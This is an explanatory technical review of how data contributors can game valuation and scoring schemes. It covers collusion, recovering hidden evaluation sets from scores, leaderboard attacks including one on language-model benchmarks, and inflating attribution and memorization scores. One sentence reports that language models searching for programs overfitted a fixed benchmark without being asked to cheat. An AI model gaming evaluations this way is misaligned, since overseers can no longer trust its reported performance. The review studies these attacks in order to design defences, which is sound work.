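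With two contributors, the one with less data can even expect the larger reward. Suppose one has eight observations in the Gaussian example, the other has four, and the evaluator sets aside a quarter of each. The contributor with eight expects 0.172 nats and the one with four expects 0.191, because the smaller contributor predicts two observations and the larger contributor predicts only one. If the evaluator instead sets aside one observation from each, the larger contributor expects 0.178 nats and the smaller 0.125. An evaluator should therefore take the same number of evaluation records from everyone, rather than the same percentage.

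### Why the contributor's own split must be left out

If the evaluator also counted a contributor's score on its own evaluation part, the contributor could control both the data being scored and the data used to score it. Sim and colleagues describe a contributor with two observations of an unknown mean. The split puts one in each part, so the contributor can raise its score by replacing both observations with their average.

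In the Gaussian example, suppose the real values are 0 and 2. Under the evaluator's model, the two parts are likely to be similar, so an honest submission scores −0.190 nats on the contributor's own split, while sending 1 and 1 scores 0.311. For true values $x_1$ and $x_2$, replacing both with their mean raises the score by $(x_1-x_2)^2/8$.

The experiments show the same problem. When Sim and colleagues included each contributor's own split in the evaluation set for the synthetic task, one contributor raised its reward by adding false records from outside its usual input range, because only its own data could predict them well.

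### Results for the two splits

Sim and colleagues set aside 25% of each dataset for evaluation, excluded the contributor's own split, and tested the same dishonest strategies as before. Submitting data honestly generally earned the highest average reward over ten random splits. When they set aside 50%, however, submitting three copies of the data earned a higher reward than honesty on the synthetic task.

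They suggest that duplication may recover some of the lost information, because the contributor knows its whole dataset while the evaluator learns from only half of it. The Gaussian example supports this. Suppose again that the contributor holds 0 and 2. The evaluator keeps half of whatever the contributor sends and scores that half alone on one observation from an honest peer.

| Submission | What the evaluator keeps | Expected score |
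|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 (the true dataset) | 0 or 2 | 0.051 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.135 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.147 |

Sending 1 four times is best because the two values left after the split produce the same posterior that the contributor got from its real data. The proof for Shapley values therefore doesn't apply to this procedure, because it requires the evaluator's model to learn from everything the contributor knows, and the split discards part of that.

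Sim and colleagues recommend keeping the evaluation parts small, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The evaluator could avoid the problem by splitting only contributor $j$'s data when $T_j$ is the evaluation set, and using everyone else's data in full. The original proof would then apply to everyone except $j$, whose reward doesn't depend on that calculation anyway.

Using submissions as evaluation data also lets a dishonest contributor harm the others. With a separate evaluation set, honest contributors' rewards mostly rose when one contributor submitted bad data. When submissions were used for evaluation, adding false records lowered the honest contributors' rewards, because some of those records ended up in the evaluation data and the honest contributors' data did not help predict them. A hospital might accept a smaller reward in order to hurt a competitor this way.

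### Agreeing on what to report

An honest contributor also has to trust its peers not to collude. The evaluator can check only whether the reports are consistent with each other, so contributors can all profit by agreeing on reports unrelated to their data.

The table shows what each contributor expects to earn in the coin example, where the evaluator has a budget of 100 dollars each time.

| Strategy | One-time rule | Repeated rule |
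|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 34.00 | 34.66 |
| One invents a toss, the other is honest (payment to the inventor) | 25.00 | 33.39 |
| Both always report heads | 50.00 | 33.77 |
| Both report heads one day and tails the next | 50.00 | 40.09 |

Under the one-time rule, both contributors receive the maximum payment if they always report heads, and the evaluator learns nothing about the coin. This is an equilibrium because a contributor who reports tails while the other reports heads gets nothing. Under the repeated rule, this strategy pays less than honesty because the reports also match those of the next day. But contributors can get around that by choosing their reports according to the date.

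Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove a general result of this kind in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or just look at its length and formatting. If everyone grades by length, their grades will agree without anyone reading the essays.

Gao and colleagues consider mechanisms that work without knowing how the students' observations are distributed and that calculate rewards only from the students' reports. Such a mechanism can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. They prove that for every such mechanism, there are situations where another equilibrium is better for everyone than the honest one. The theorem doesn't apply to the rules for datasets, because those use a known statistical model, but the coin example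 shows that knowing the model doesn't solve the problem.

It is less clear whether people actually coordinate this way. Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. A few hospitals that already work together could coordinate much more easily than anonymous strangers online.

### Shared and copied records

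Contributors' data can also be related without any agreement between them. The independence assumption fails if two hospitals include the same public dataset, or if one has obtained a copy of the other's records.

In the Gaussian example, suppose two contributors each submit the same public record, with value 1. Each scores 0.311 nats for predicting a record that the evaluator could have downloaded for free. A contributor who knows about the overlap can raise its score to 0.394 by reporting 2 instead, or to nearly 0.597 by sending many copies of the true record.

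Chen and colleagues advise the evaluator to remove entries that cause such correlations or to add parameters that account for them. Both methods require the evaluator to know what the contributors share, and a search for identical records misses altered copies.

### A few trusted records

An evaluator who can get a small amount of trustworthy data might use it to check some contributors directly and rely on peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues found that this combination needs more checks than a simpler scheme that checks a participant with some probability and otherwise pays a fixed amount.

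In the coin example, suppose looking at a toss costs a contributor 3 dollars. With probability $p$, the evaluator compares the contributor's report with a trusted toss and pays 50 dollars if they match. Otherwise, it pays a fixed amount. An honest report matches 68% of the time and an invented one 50%, so an honest contributor earns $9p$ dollars more on average. This covers the cost of looking when $9p \ge 3$, so the evaluator has to check at least a third of the time.

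If the evaluator uses the one-time peer prediction rule otherwise, always reporting heads earns 16 dollars more than honesty whenever there is no check. For the honest equilibrium to be the better one, the checks must make up for this too:

$$9p - 16(1-p) \ge 3$$

The evaluator must now check at least 76% of the time. The simpler scheme also makes honesty the best choice whatever the other contributors do, because their reports don't affect the payment. Gao and colleagues prove that the scheme needs fewer checks than any suitable peer prediction mechanism they knew of. Their own grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

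Their theorem covers reports about separate items, like essays, rather than whole datasets. It still suggests that an evaluator with a few trustworthy records should use them to score some contributors and pay the rest a flat rate, as long as contributors can't tell in advance who will be scored.

### Comparing means

Other peer-based mechanisms need less agreement about the statistical model. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) describes a marketplace where buyers want to know the mean of a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$, and nobody has a prior for the mean. A broker asks two contributors to collect data and reduces each one's payment by $d$ times the squared difference between their averages.

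The broker chooses $d$ so that each contributor collects the requested number of records, $N$. Suppose each record costs $c$ to collect. A contributor who collects $n$ records and reports them honestly pays $cn$ for collection and expects to lose $d\sigma^2/n$ because of the noise in its own average. With $d = cN^2/\sigma^2$, the total is

$$cn + \frac{cN^2}{n}$$

which is smallest at $n = N$.

Collection is cheapest when the contributor with the lowest costs collects all but one of the records and the contributor with the next-lowest costs collects the last. In expectation, that single record is enough to keep the main contributor honest, but it makes payments very volatile. If the main contributor collects 99 records at 1 dollar each, its payment has a standard deviation of about 14,000 dollars, and on bad draws the contributor would owe the broker a large sum.

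Contributors are also assumed to have no prior and to judge each strategy by its worst expected result over all possible means. A contributor with the prior from the Gaussian example would shift its average towards zero, as it would under the earlier rule that paid for low squared error.

Even in this simple setting, Chen and colleagues prove that no mechanism can make collecting data and reporting it honestly a contributor's best strategy regardless of what the others do. If the others collect nothing, a contributor can invent data from any normal distribution, and the broker has no other data to check it against.

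### Comparing whole distributions

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares entire distributions, not just means, using a method similar to the Cramér–von Mises test. This test measures how much two samples differ by comparing the share of each that lies below various values.

The evaluator draws one record $T$ at random from the other contributors' data and calls the remaining records $Z$. It then uses contributor $i$'s submission to guess what share of $Z$ is at or below $T$. The contributor's loss is the squared error of this guess:

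$$L_i = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[F_Z(T) \mid D_i, T\big] - F_Z(T)\Big)^2$$

where $F_Z(T)$ is the actual share. In the Gaussian example, if the contributor submits 1 and $T$ is 2, the best guess is 81%. Since the evaluator already makes the best possible guess from the submission, an honest contributor can't improve it by sending something else.

The loss always lies between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can keep payments non-negative and within its budget for any data distribution. Clinton and colleagues present this as an advantage over the 2020 rule, whose scores can be unbounded. For images and text, they use a neural network to convert each record into a list of numbers, then average the losses over those numbers.

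This version still needs a prior. A simpler version replaces the best guess with the share of the contributor's own records at or below $T$, to which the evaluator may add some of the others' records. If the two samples being compared have $a$ and $b$ records, a contributor can't reduce its expected loss by lying by more than

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac1a + \tfrac1b\right)$$

The guarantee doesn't rule out a lie that eliminates a contributor's expected loss, because the expected loss from being honest is no larger than this amount.

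In one experiment, 100 contributors held 500 sentences each, and one of them added 500 fake sentences written by Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. That contributor's average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Adding fake pictures of flowers to 1,000 real ones raised the loss from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Standard statistical tests also caught both kinds of fakes, but in a simulation with coin tosses, each test rewarded at least one way of adding invented data, while the version with a prior did not. Much stronger generators now exist, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would catch the fakes a contributor could make today.

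Both 2025 mechanisms also assume that all contributors draw their data from the same distribution. The 2020 rule by Chen and colleagues allows each dataset to have its own relationship to the parameters, as long as the evaluator knows that relationship. Under the 2025 mechanisms, a children's hospital would lose money for honestly submitting records that differ from everyone else's, even though the joint model may need those records most.

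## Learning the evaluation set from scores and repeated items

The truthfulness guarantees described so far apply to a contributor who submits once and sees the score afterwards. But an evaluator may want to score several versions of a dataset, or use the same evaluation set for years. Contributors then learn something about the evaluation set from each score, and after enough scores they no longer have the beliefs that the proofs assume.

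### Solving for a hidden point

In the Gaussian example, suppose the evaluation set is one hidden point $t$ and the evaluator returns exact PMI scores. A contributor who submits the single value $r$ gets

$$U(r) = \tfrac12\log\tfrac43 + \frac{4rt - r^2 - t^2}{12}$$

A contributor who submits 0 and then 2 gets two scores that differ by $(2t-1)/3$. If $t = 2$, the scores are −0.189 and 0.811. They differ by 1, so the contributor can work out that $t$ is 2.

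Even one score is often enough to determine $t$. Each score fits two values of $t$, which add up to $4r$, where $r$ is the number the contributor submits. If the contributor submits 10, the two values add up to 40, so one of them is at least 20, and the prior practically rules out values that large.

With $m$ evaluation points that sum to $S$, the same two submissions give scores that differ by $(2S-m)/(m+2)$. A contributor that knows $m$ can solve for $S$, and one that doesn't can find both with a third score. It can't learn the individual points from any number of scores, because the PMI score depends on the evaluation set only through the posterior it produces. But $m$ and $S$ are enough to calculate the score of every dataset it could send and choose the one that pays most.

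Shapley values don't prevent this. Suppose a second contributor has submitted $x$, and the first submits 0 and then 2, receiving a Shapley value each time. The second value minus the first is $(7t-x)/12 - \tfrac14$, so the first contributor can work out $7t-x$, though not $t$ or $x$ separately. That is enough to find its best report, which is $(7t-x)/3$.

Limiting each contributor to one submission isn't enough if the evaluator keeps using the same set. Two hospitals that honestly submitted 0 and 2 can compare their payments, work out $t$ and tell a third hospital that joins later.

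### Reading labels from one score

The evaluator could publish the evaluation patients' features and hide only their diagnoses without affecting the proof for a single submission, but publishing the features makes the diagnoses much easier to recover from scores. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a submitter who chooses predictions carefully can recover every hidden label from one exact log score.

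For example, suppose there are three patients, and $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 1 for those who are ill and 0 for the others. If the predicted odds of illness are 2, 4 and 16 to 1, the total log score is a known constant plus

$$(y_1 + 2y_2 + 4y_3)\log 2$$

Each of the eight possible combinations of diagnoses gives a different total. A data contributor may be able to set the predictions indirectly, through its data. If the model predicts the share of ill people among training records with the same features, the contributor can send records of two ill people and one healthy person whose features match the first patient's, four ill and one healthy for the second patient, and sixteen ill and one healthy for the third.

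The odds needed grow extremely fast with the number of patients, so a single score can reveal many labels only if the evaluator reports it with enormous precision. Aggarwal and colleagues also give versions of the attack that work with limited precision and with noisy scores.

Contributors who submit programs rather than data can learn even more. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) describes a program that checks whether a fact is true of the private test data, then performs well if it is and badly if it isn't. The paper uses the US government's face recognition tests as a case study, where a score could reveal whether a particular person's photograph is in the private collection.

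### Competition leaderboards

Researchers studied this problem in machine learning competitions before studying it in data valuation. On Kaggle, a competition platform, participants typically receive test records without labels, submit predicted labels, see a score and try again.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no model. A participant submits random yes-or-no labels many times, keeps the submissions that scored better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each record. Each kept submission beats chance only slightly on the hidden labels, but the vote combines these small advantages. On any other records, the vote is right only half the time. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 4,000 labels, a normal approximation gives about 57% after 400 submissions and 61% after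 1,000.

Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score soon became badly misleading, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Their theorem still holds when scores are accurate only to within $1/\sqrt n$, or about 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the attack.

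Their solution, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Because the error rate lies between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 new announcements, however many submissions there are. This limits how much a participant can learn. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable margin, the announced best score is unlikely to be wrong by more than a constant times

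$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions makes the attack on an ordinary leaderboard ten times as effective, but raises the Ladder's bound by only 13%. The Ladder also had little effect on honest participants. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed.

The bound assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of evaluation data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has.

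### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) considered an analyst who repeatedly tests new ideas on the same holdout (evaluation) set. Under their Thresholdout method, the analyst submits a function of a record, such as whether a model classifies it correctly. If the function's averages on the training data and the holdout set are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout average with random noise added.

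The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means replacing any one record in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any answer. Analysts therefore can't learn much about individual records or fit their models closely to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the two averages differ grows no faster than the square of that size.

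Dwork and colleagues also bound the risk of a misleading result by how much information the analyst receives. After $b$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories. If each history leads to a misleading result with probability at most $\beta$, the overall probability is at most $2^b\beta$. This bound holds for any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, including whether a PMI score exceeds some threshold. But it helps only if the holdout set is large enough to make $\beta$ tiny. With a single hidden point, the answers to ten well-chosen questions can narrow down its position by a factor of about 1,000.

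### What carries over to datasets

The Ladder applies directly if the evaluator trains a model on each submitted dataset and scores the model by accuracy or average Brier score. Its proof allows participants to choose their submissions in any way. But the Ladder reveals nothing new about submissions that don't set a record, while an evaluator who pays for every dataset has to reveal a number each time.

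The Ladder prevents a contributor's announced score from being much better than its model's real performance, but it doesn't guarantee that honesty is the contributor's best strategy. When the score is accuracy, a contributor can still gain by matching the mix of patients in the evaluation set. Improvements smaller than the margin earn nothing, which weakens the incentive to be honest about small differences.

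The PMI score is harder to protect because it is unbounded. If the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest 0.1 in the Gaussian example, a contributor who submits 0 and 2 can locate $t$ to within 0.15. Submitting 0 and 200 locates it to within 0.0015, because the larger value magnifies the effect of $t$ on the score while the rounding error stays the same. Adding noise fails for the same reason. Even with noise of standard deviation 1 on each score, submitting 0 and 200 locates $t$ with a standard error of about 0.02.

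If $t$ is 2, submitting 200 gives a score of about −3,200 nats. This deters contributors who have to pay for negative scores, but not those who receive practice scores for free. An evaluator who wants to rely on rounding or noise should therefore limit the range of reported values or use a bounded score.

Reporting several scores per submission weakens the protection further. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria that users can weight as they like. Many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting, and the evaluator has something new to announce for each one. To remain reliable in the worst case, the evaluation set has to grow only with $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but with $\sqrt k$ once the number of criteria is itself proportional to $\log k$.

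They also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. A final router then sent each question to the model chosen by most of the routers that had done well. The table shows how often this final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions. Under per-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. Under overall feedback, the attacker saw a score only if it set a new record.

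| Benchmark | Per-task feedback | Overall feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than a hospital is likely to send by hand. Still, an evaluator who reports separate scores for children, adults and elderly patients gives contributors the more useful kind of feedback.

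### Evidence from ordinary reuse

People who reuse a test set without trying to attack it usually do much less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews this evidence. When researchers collected new test sets for established benchmarks, accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

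This is only partly reassuring for data valuation, where contributors are paid for each increase in the score. Automated search also makes it easy to try many versions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that language models searching for better programs fitted those programs to a fixed benchmark without being asked to cheat. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

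### Private data used to score other data

*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to data valuation. A developer uses a small private dataset to score millions of public images, then trains a model on the highest-scoring ones. The attacker knows the public images and the scoring method, has a list of candidates for the private set, and tries to find out which candidates the developer used.

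One method scores each public image by its similarity to the nearest private image. For each public image, the attacker gives a vote to the candidate that would produce exactly this score and takes a vote away from every candidate that would produce a higher one, since those candidates can't be in the private set. A private image that isn't nearest to any public image doesn't affect any score, so the attack can't detect it. This protected 98% of the private images in one medical dataset and 34% in a set of everyday photographs.

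Releasing only the list of selected images didn't prevent the attack. A second algorithm guessed a private set, ran the selection, compared the result with the real list and adjusted the guess. It recovered every private image that was nearest to at least one public image. A buyer that keeps all scores secret can therefore still reveal its evaluation data through what it buys.

Wahdany and colleagues then added noise for differential privacy, where a lower $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The private set in this test was 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table shows the share of private images the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the others as private. TRAK, a second scoring method, estimates a public image's effect on the model's performance on each private image and averages these estimates.

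| Noise | Nearest-image score | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 100% |
| $\varepsilon = 100$ | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Random guessing would identify 1%. Elsewhere in the paper, attacks on TRAK scores barely beat chance, so the protection that averaging gives the private set depends on the attack. Because each TRAK score is a linear combination of unknowns, an attacker with enough scores can solve for the unknowns, much as in the Gaussian example. Wahdany and colleagues leave to future work a thorough study of how much the noise harms data selection.

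### Hidden check questions

Companies that pay people to label data online have long used a similar defence. They mix in questions whose answers they already know, often called gold questions, and reject workers who get too many wrong. Workers see the gold questions but don't know which ones they are. Experts have to answer these questions first, so there are usually few of them, and many workers see the same ones.

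Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters is Gold* that workers can exploit this repetition by pooling information. They designed a browser plugin that turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the question's text or the worker's identity, and similar questions have similar fingerprints. The server counts how often each question appears, uses the counts to split the questions into common and rare, and warns workers about the common ones.

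Checco and colleagues modelled a job with 2,000 ordinary questions, each shown to three workers, and 100 check questions. Every worker started with a quiz of ten check questions, then got pages of nine ordinary questions and one check question. In the model, a question counts as recognised once it has appeared more than three times. They report that the probability of recognising a check question is above 99.9% after 50 workers have done one page each. That seems too high, since a binomial calculation with these settings gives about 81%. Reaching 99.9% takes about 115 workers, when still only about a sixth of the job is done.

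The researchers also replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers had labelled political texts. They assumed that all workers used the plugin, answered flagged questions as they originally had, and guessed on the rest. In the larger job, with 230 workers and 4.3% check questions, workers saved about half their time after an initial phase, and their accuracy on the checks fell by 4%. In some versions of the smaller job, they needed only a fifth of the original time. Average accuracy stayed above 70%, the level required to avoid rejection. If only a tenth of the workers had taken part, they would have saved almost no time.

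Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) had 244 workers classify complaints in clothing reviews. When a plugin correctly flagged every check question, workers spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the others. Average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% without the plugin to 87.3%, and the time per page didn't change significantly. When the plugin missed a third of the checks and was unsure about another third, workers did no better or worse than without it.

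The researchers suggest that workers may have felt less stress once they knew where the checks were. But the experiment was short, and the workers knew that the task's designer had supplied the plugin. They might act differently with a tool of their own.

Several defences turned out to be expensive or weak:

- Raising the share of check questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add an estimated 54% to the cost of the job.
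- Always showing the check question that workers had seen least made no significant difference in simulation.
- Rejecting workers who answer too fast also punishes honest workers who are quick, and cheats can get around it by working on several tasks at once.
- Generating a new check question each time would work well if the questions looked different enough, but requires careful design.

Checco and colleagues also recommend keeping workers for longer. Fewer new workers then take the opening quiz, so each check question appears less often.

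Another option is to show workers the checks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that openly testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than either alone, and that adding warnings and bonuses helped further. This can work for labelling because workers learn from the tests and can apply the same care to other questions. In data valuation, however, a contributor who knows the evaluation set can copy it.

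### Comparing the remedies

An evaluator can reduce what contributors learn from scores in several ways:

| Remedy | What contributors can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One submission each | The evaluation set, if they pool scores | No chance to correct mistakes |
| Delayed scores | Nothing until the evaluator releases them | Contributors wait for payment |
| Rounded scores | Less per score, unless the score is unbounded | Small improvements may earn nothing |
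| Added noise | Less per score, but noise averages out | Payments vary more |
| Separate feedback and payment sets | The feedback set | Fewer records for each purpose |
| New evaluation data each round | General facts about the population | The evaluator has to keep collecting data |

Allowing each contributor only one submission works well with delaying the scores. The evaluator can wait until everyone has submitted, pay everyone at once and never use that evaluation set again. A contributor who works out the hidden data afterwards can't change what it sent.

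Adding noise that averages to zero leaves each submission's expected payment unchanged, so the truthfulness proof still holds. Ordinary rounding changes expected payments and can make a small lie profitable. The evaluator can avoid this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. Noise protects against repeated scoring only if the evaluator also limits the number of scores, since a contributor could otherwise submit nearly identical datasets and average their scores.

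Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test data during a competition and uses the other part to determine the final ranking and any prizes. The attack with random labels would raise the scores shown during the competition but not the final ones. An evaluator could likewise give data contributors practice scores on one set and pay them for a single final submission scored on another.

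Using new evaluation data in every round gives the strongest protection, but the data can be hard to obtain. In the heart disease experiment by Sim and colleagues, the evaluation set was 30% of 990 records, or 297. Ten rounds with new sets of this size would need 2,970 records, three times the whole dataset. Splitting the 297 records into ten parts would make payments much noisier and reduce the penalty for lying.

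Old scores also remain informative about the population, even if the next evaluation set is new. The evaluator can publish each set after use and treat it as common knowledge in later rounds, as *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* does with released samples. Contributors then can't earn money by sending back what they learned from it.

### Data that do not exist yet

The evaluator doesn't need to keep anything secret if it scores submissions on data that nobody has yet. Numerai, a hedge fund, does this with predictions of stock returns, which its contributors submit instead of datasets. It combines the predictions into a model it uses for trading.

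According to Numerai's *Submissions* page, a new round opens every day from Tuesday to Saturday, usually for one hour. Participants can upload as many versions as they like during that time, but only the last valid one counts. They can't use scores to choose between versions, because the first scores for the round arrive days later. The final results come after about three months.

Participants can stake Numerai's cryptocurrency on their predictions. Numerai pays them more of it for good scores and destroys part of the stake for negative ones. The scores measure how well the predictions match later returns and how much they contribute to the combined model. Measuring this contribution has a similar purpose to valuing a dataset by what it adds to other contributors' data.

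About 64 rounds overlap at any time, and participants receive daily score updates on earlier rounds while they prepare new predictions. These updates cover only past days, so they don't reveal the returns that will decide the next round. Numerai's *Scoring* page says that nobody can erase a model's past scores. A participant can still start several new models and point to whichever did best, although staking on all of them would be expensive.

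An evaluator could use the same approach for datasets by training models on the data hospitals submit in January and scoring those models on patients diagnosed over the next three months. The PMI score would remain truthful if those patients followed the agreed statistical model. A hospital that expected the patient population or diagnostic practice to change might adjust its data to match, as with any other disagreement about the model. The new records would also have to come from outside the contributing hospitals, since a hospital that diagnoses the patients used for scoring can influence the evaluation set.

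## Manipulations that do not need the evaluation set

An evaluator can keep its evaluation set secret, or evaluate on data collected later, and still overpay for manipulated data. The truthfulness proofs assume that a contributor submits one dataset under one name, and that the evaluator trains a Bayesian model on it and applies a strictly proper scoring rule. Many valuation systems violate at least one of these assumptions, and a contributor can exploit the violation without knowing any evaluation records.

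### Small changes to real records

Developers of large models often pay for data using *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training record influenced the model's output on each evaluation record. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a contributor can inflate these payments. In their setting, the developer pays only for the 100 most influential training records for each evaluation record, at a fixed amount each, because estimates for less influential records are unreliable. A contributor's share is the fraction of these paid places that its records fill.

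The developer retrains the model from time to time, keeps most of the old training data and draws new evaluation records from the same population. The attacker joins in the second round with real records that it may alter only slightly. It never sees the developer's training records, evaluation records, model parameters or attribution scores. What else it must know depends on the attack:

- In the *Shadow Attack*, the contributor can get data similar to the developer's and knows how the developer trains the model. It trains imitation models, uses its own similar data in place of the hidden evaluation set, and alters its records to have more influence on the imitations.
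- In the *Outlier Attack*, the contributor knows nothing about the developer's data but can send inputs to the earlier model and read its predictions. It alters its records so that the model is less confident of their correct labels.

The Outlier Attack works because many attribution methods give unusual records more influence. Suppose a developer estimates a mean $m$ from thousands of values. To a first approximation, a training value $x$ reduces the squared error on an evaluation point $t$ in proportion to $(t-m)(x-m)$. Suppose also that $m$ is 0 and the developer pays only for the most influential value on each evaluation point. A contributor who reports 0.5 earns nothing, because others hold larger values. If the contributor instead reports 10, and nobody else's value is as extreme, they are paid for every evaluation point above the mean, which is about half of the points. Reporting 10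 increases the error on points below the mean by as much as it reduces the error on those above, but the developer deducts nothing for the increase.

The attacker uses the old model to measure how unusual its records are, but the developer uses the new model to set payments. For influence functions, an attribution method based on this kind of approximation, Wang and colleagues prove that changing one of $n$ training records shifts the scores by only about $1/n$. Records that would have been influential in the old model therefore tend to be influential in the new one.

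In three of the five settings below, the attacker supplied 100 of 11,000 training records. The last two columns show the attacker's payment as a multiple of what the same records earned unaltered.

| Training data | Model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits) | Small neural network | Data Shapley | 2.9 | 1.9 |
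| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare's plays | Small language model | TRAK | not tested | 2.6 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as inflation "by at least 200%" for the Shadow Attack and 185% to 643% for the Outlier Attack. Those percentages are the new payment divided by the old one, so 185% means an 85% increase.

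The Shadow Attack works without an exact copy of the developer's model. On the photographs, imitating the model with a smaller network, ResNet-9, still doubled the payment. Random noise of the same size made almost no difference on the digits, but on the photographs it raised the attacker's share from 0.95% to 1.25%. The Outlier Attack raised it to 1.76%, so noise alone produced more than a third of that gain.

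None of this contradicts the truthfulness proofs. Under the log score, a contributor expects the prediction based on its true dataset to score highest. An attribution score, by contrast, estimates how much a record influences a fitted model, and its formula does not make the unaltered record the best one to submit. Paying only for the top ranks favours extreme records even more.

Under the PMI score, the Shadow attacker would instead expect to earn most by also submitting its collection of similar data. That collection carries information about the model's parameters, so it would belong to the attacker's true dataset. But a developer can't easily switch to the PMI score, because it requires a posterior over all the parameters of a neural network.

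### Scores that use no evaluation set

A marketplace may not know what its buyers will use the data for, and so have no natural evaluation set. One alternative is to test each record on itself. The *memorization score* of a record with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ is

$$\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with record } i] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

where $h$ is the trained classifier and the probabilities reflect randomness in training. If models label a typical picture of a 7 correctly 99% of the time with or without that picture in the training data, its score is zero. If they label a strange one correctly 95% of the time with it and 10% without it, its score is 0.85. The score has some value as a measure of usefulness, because earlier research found that models need to learn such rare examples to reach high accuracy.

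A seller can therefore raise its score with images that a model would label correctly only if it had trained on them. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) tested several ways of altering images while keeping their labels. The best one replaced each image with the pseudoinverse of its pixel matrix, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. The seller needs only its own images for this, and doesn't have to know how other sellers' data are distributed or which memorization score the marketplace uses.

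The table shows results for VGG-11, an image classifier. Do and colleagues trained only 100 models for each set of scores, whereas the original method calls for thousands.

| Images | Score of unaltered images | Gain with 10 altered images | Gain with 1,000 altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.01 | +0.62 | +0.20 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.08 | +0.58 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.23 | +0.43 | +0.09 |

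The gain shrinks as the seller alters more images, probably because the model can learn about one altered image from the others.

These altered images are much easier to spot than those in the Shadow and Outlier Attacks. When the researchers changed images just enough to push them across the model's decision boundary, the substitutes for the memorization score that take less compute hardly changed. Do and colleagues reply that people can't inspect large datasets by hand and that odd-looking images are sometimes useful for training. A marketplace could still use an automatic filter to reject images unlike any natural picture.

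Do and colleagues conclude that a marketplace can prevent this kind of manipulation only by giving up some accuracy or by using training that is stable when one record changes. Their theorem, as stated, is weaker. It shows only that some algorithm with low memorization scores is inaccurate, not that every such algorithm is. Stability does limit the scores, since under differentially private training at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ no record's score can exceed about $e^{0.1}-1 = 0.105$. But that limit also applies to rare, useful records from honest sellers, so the marketplace would lose most of what it wanted to measure.

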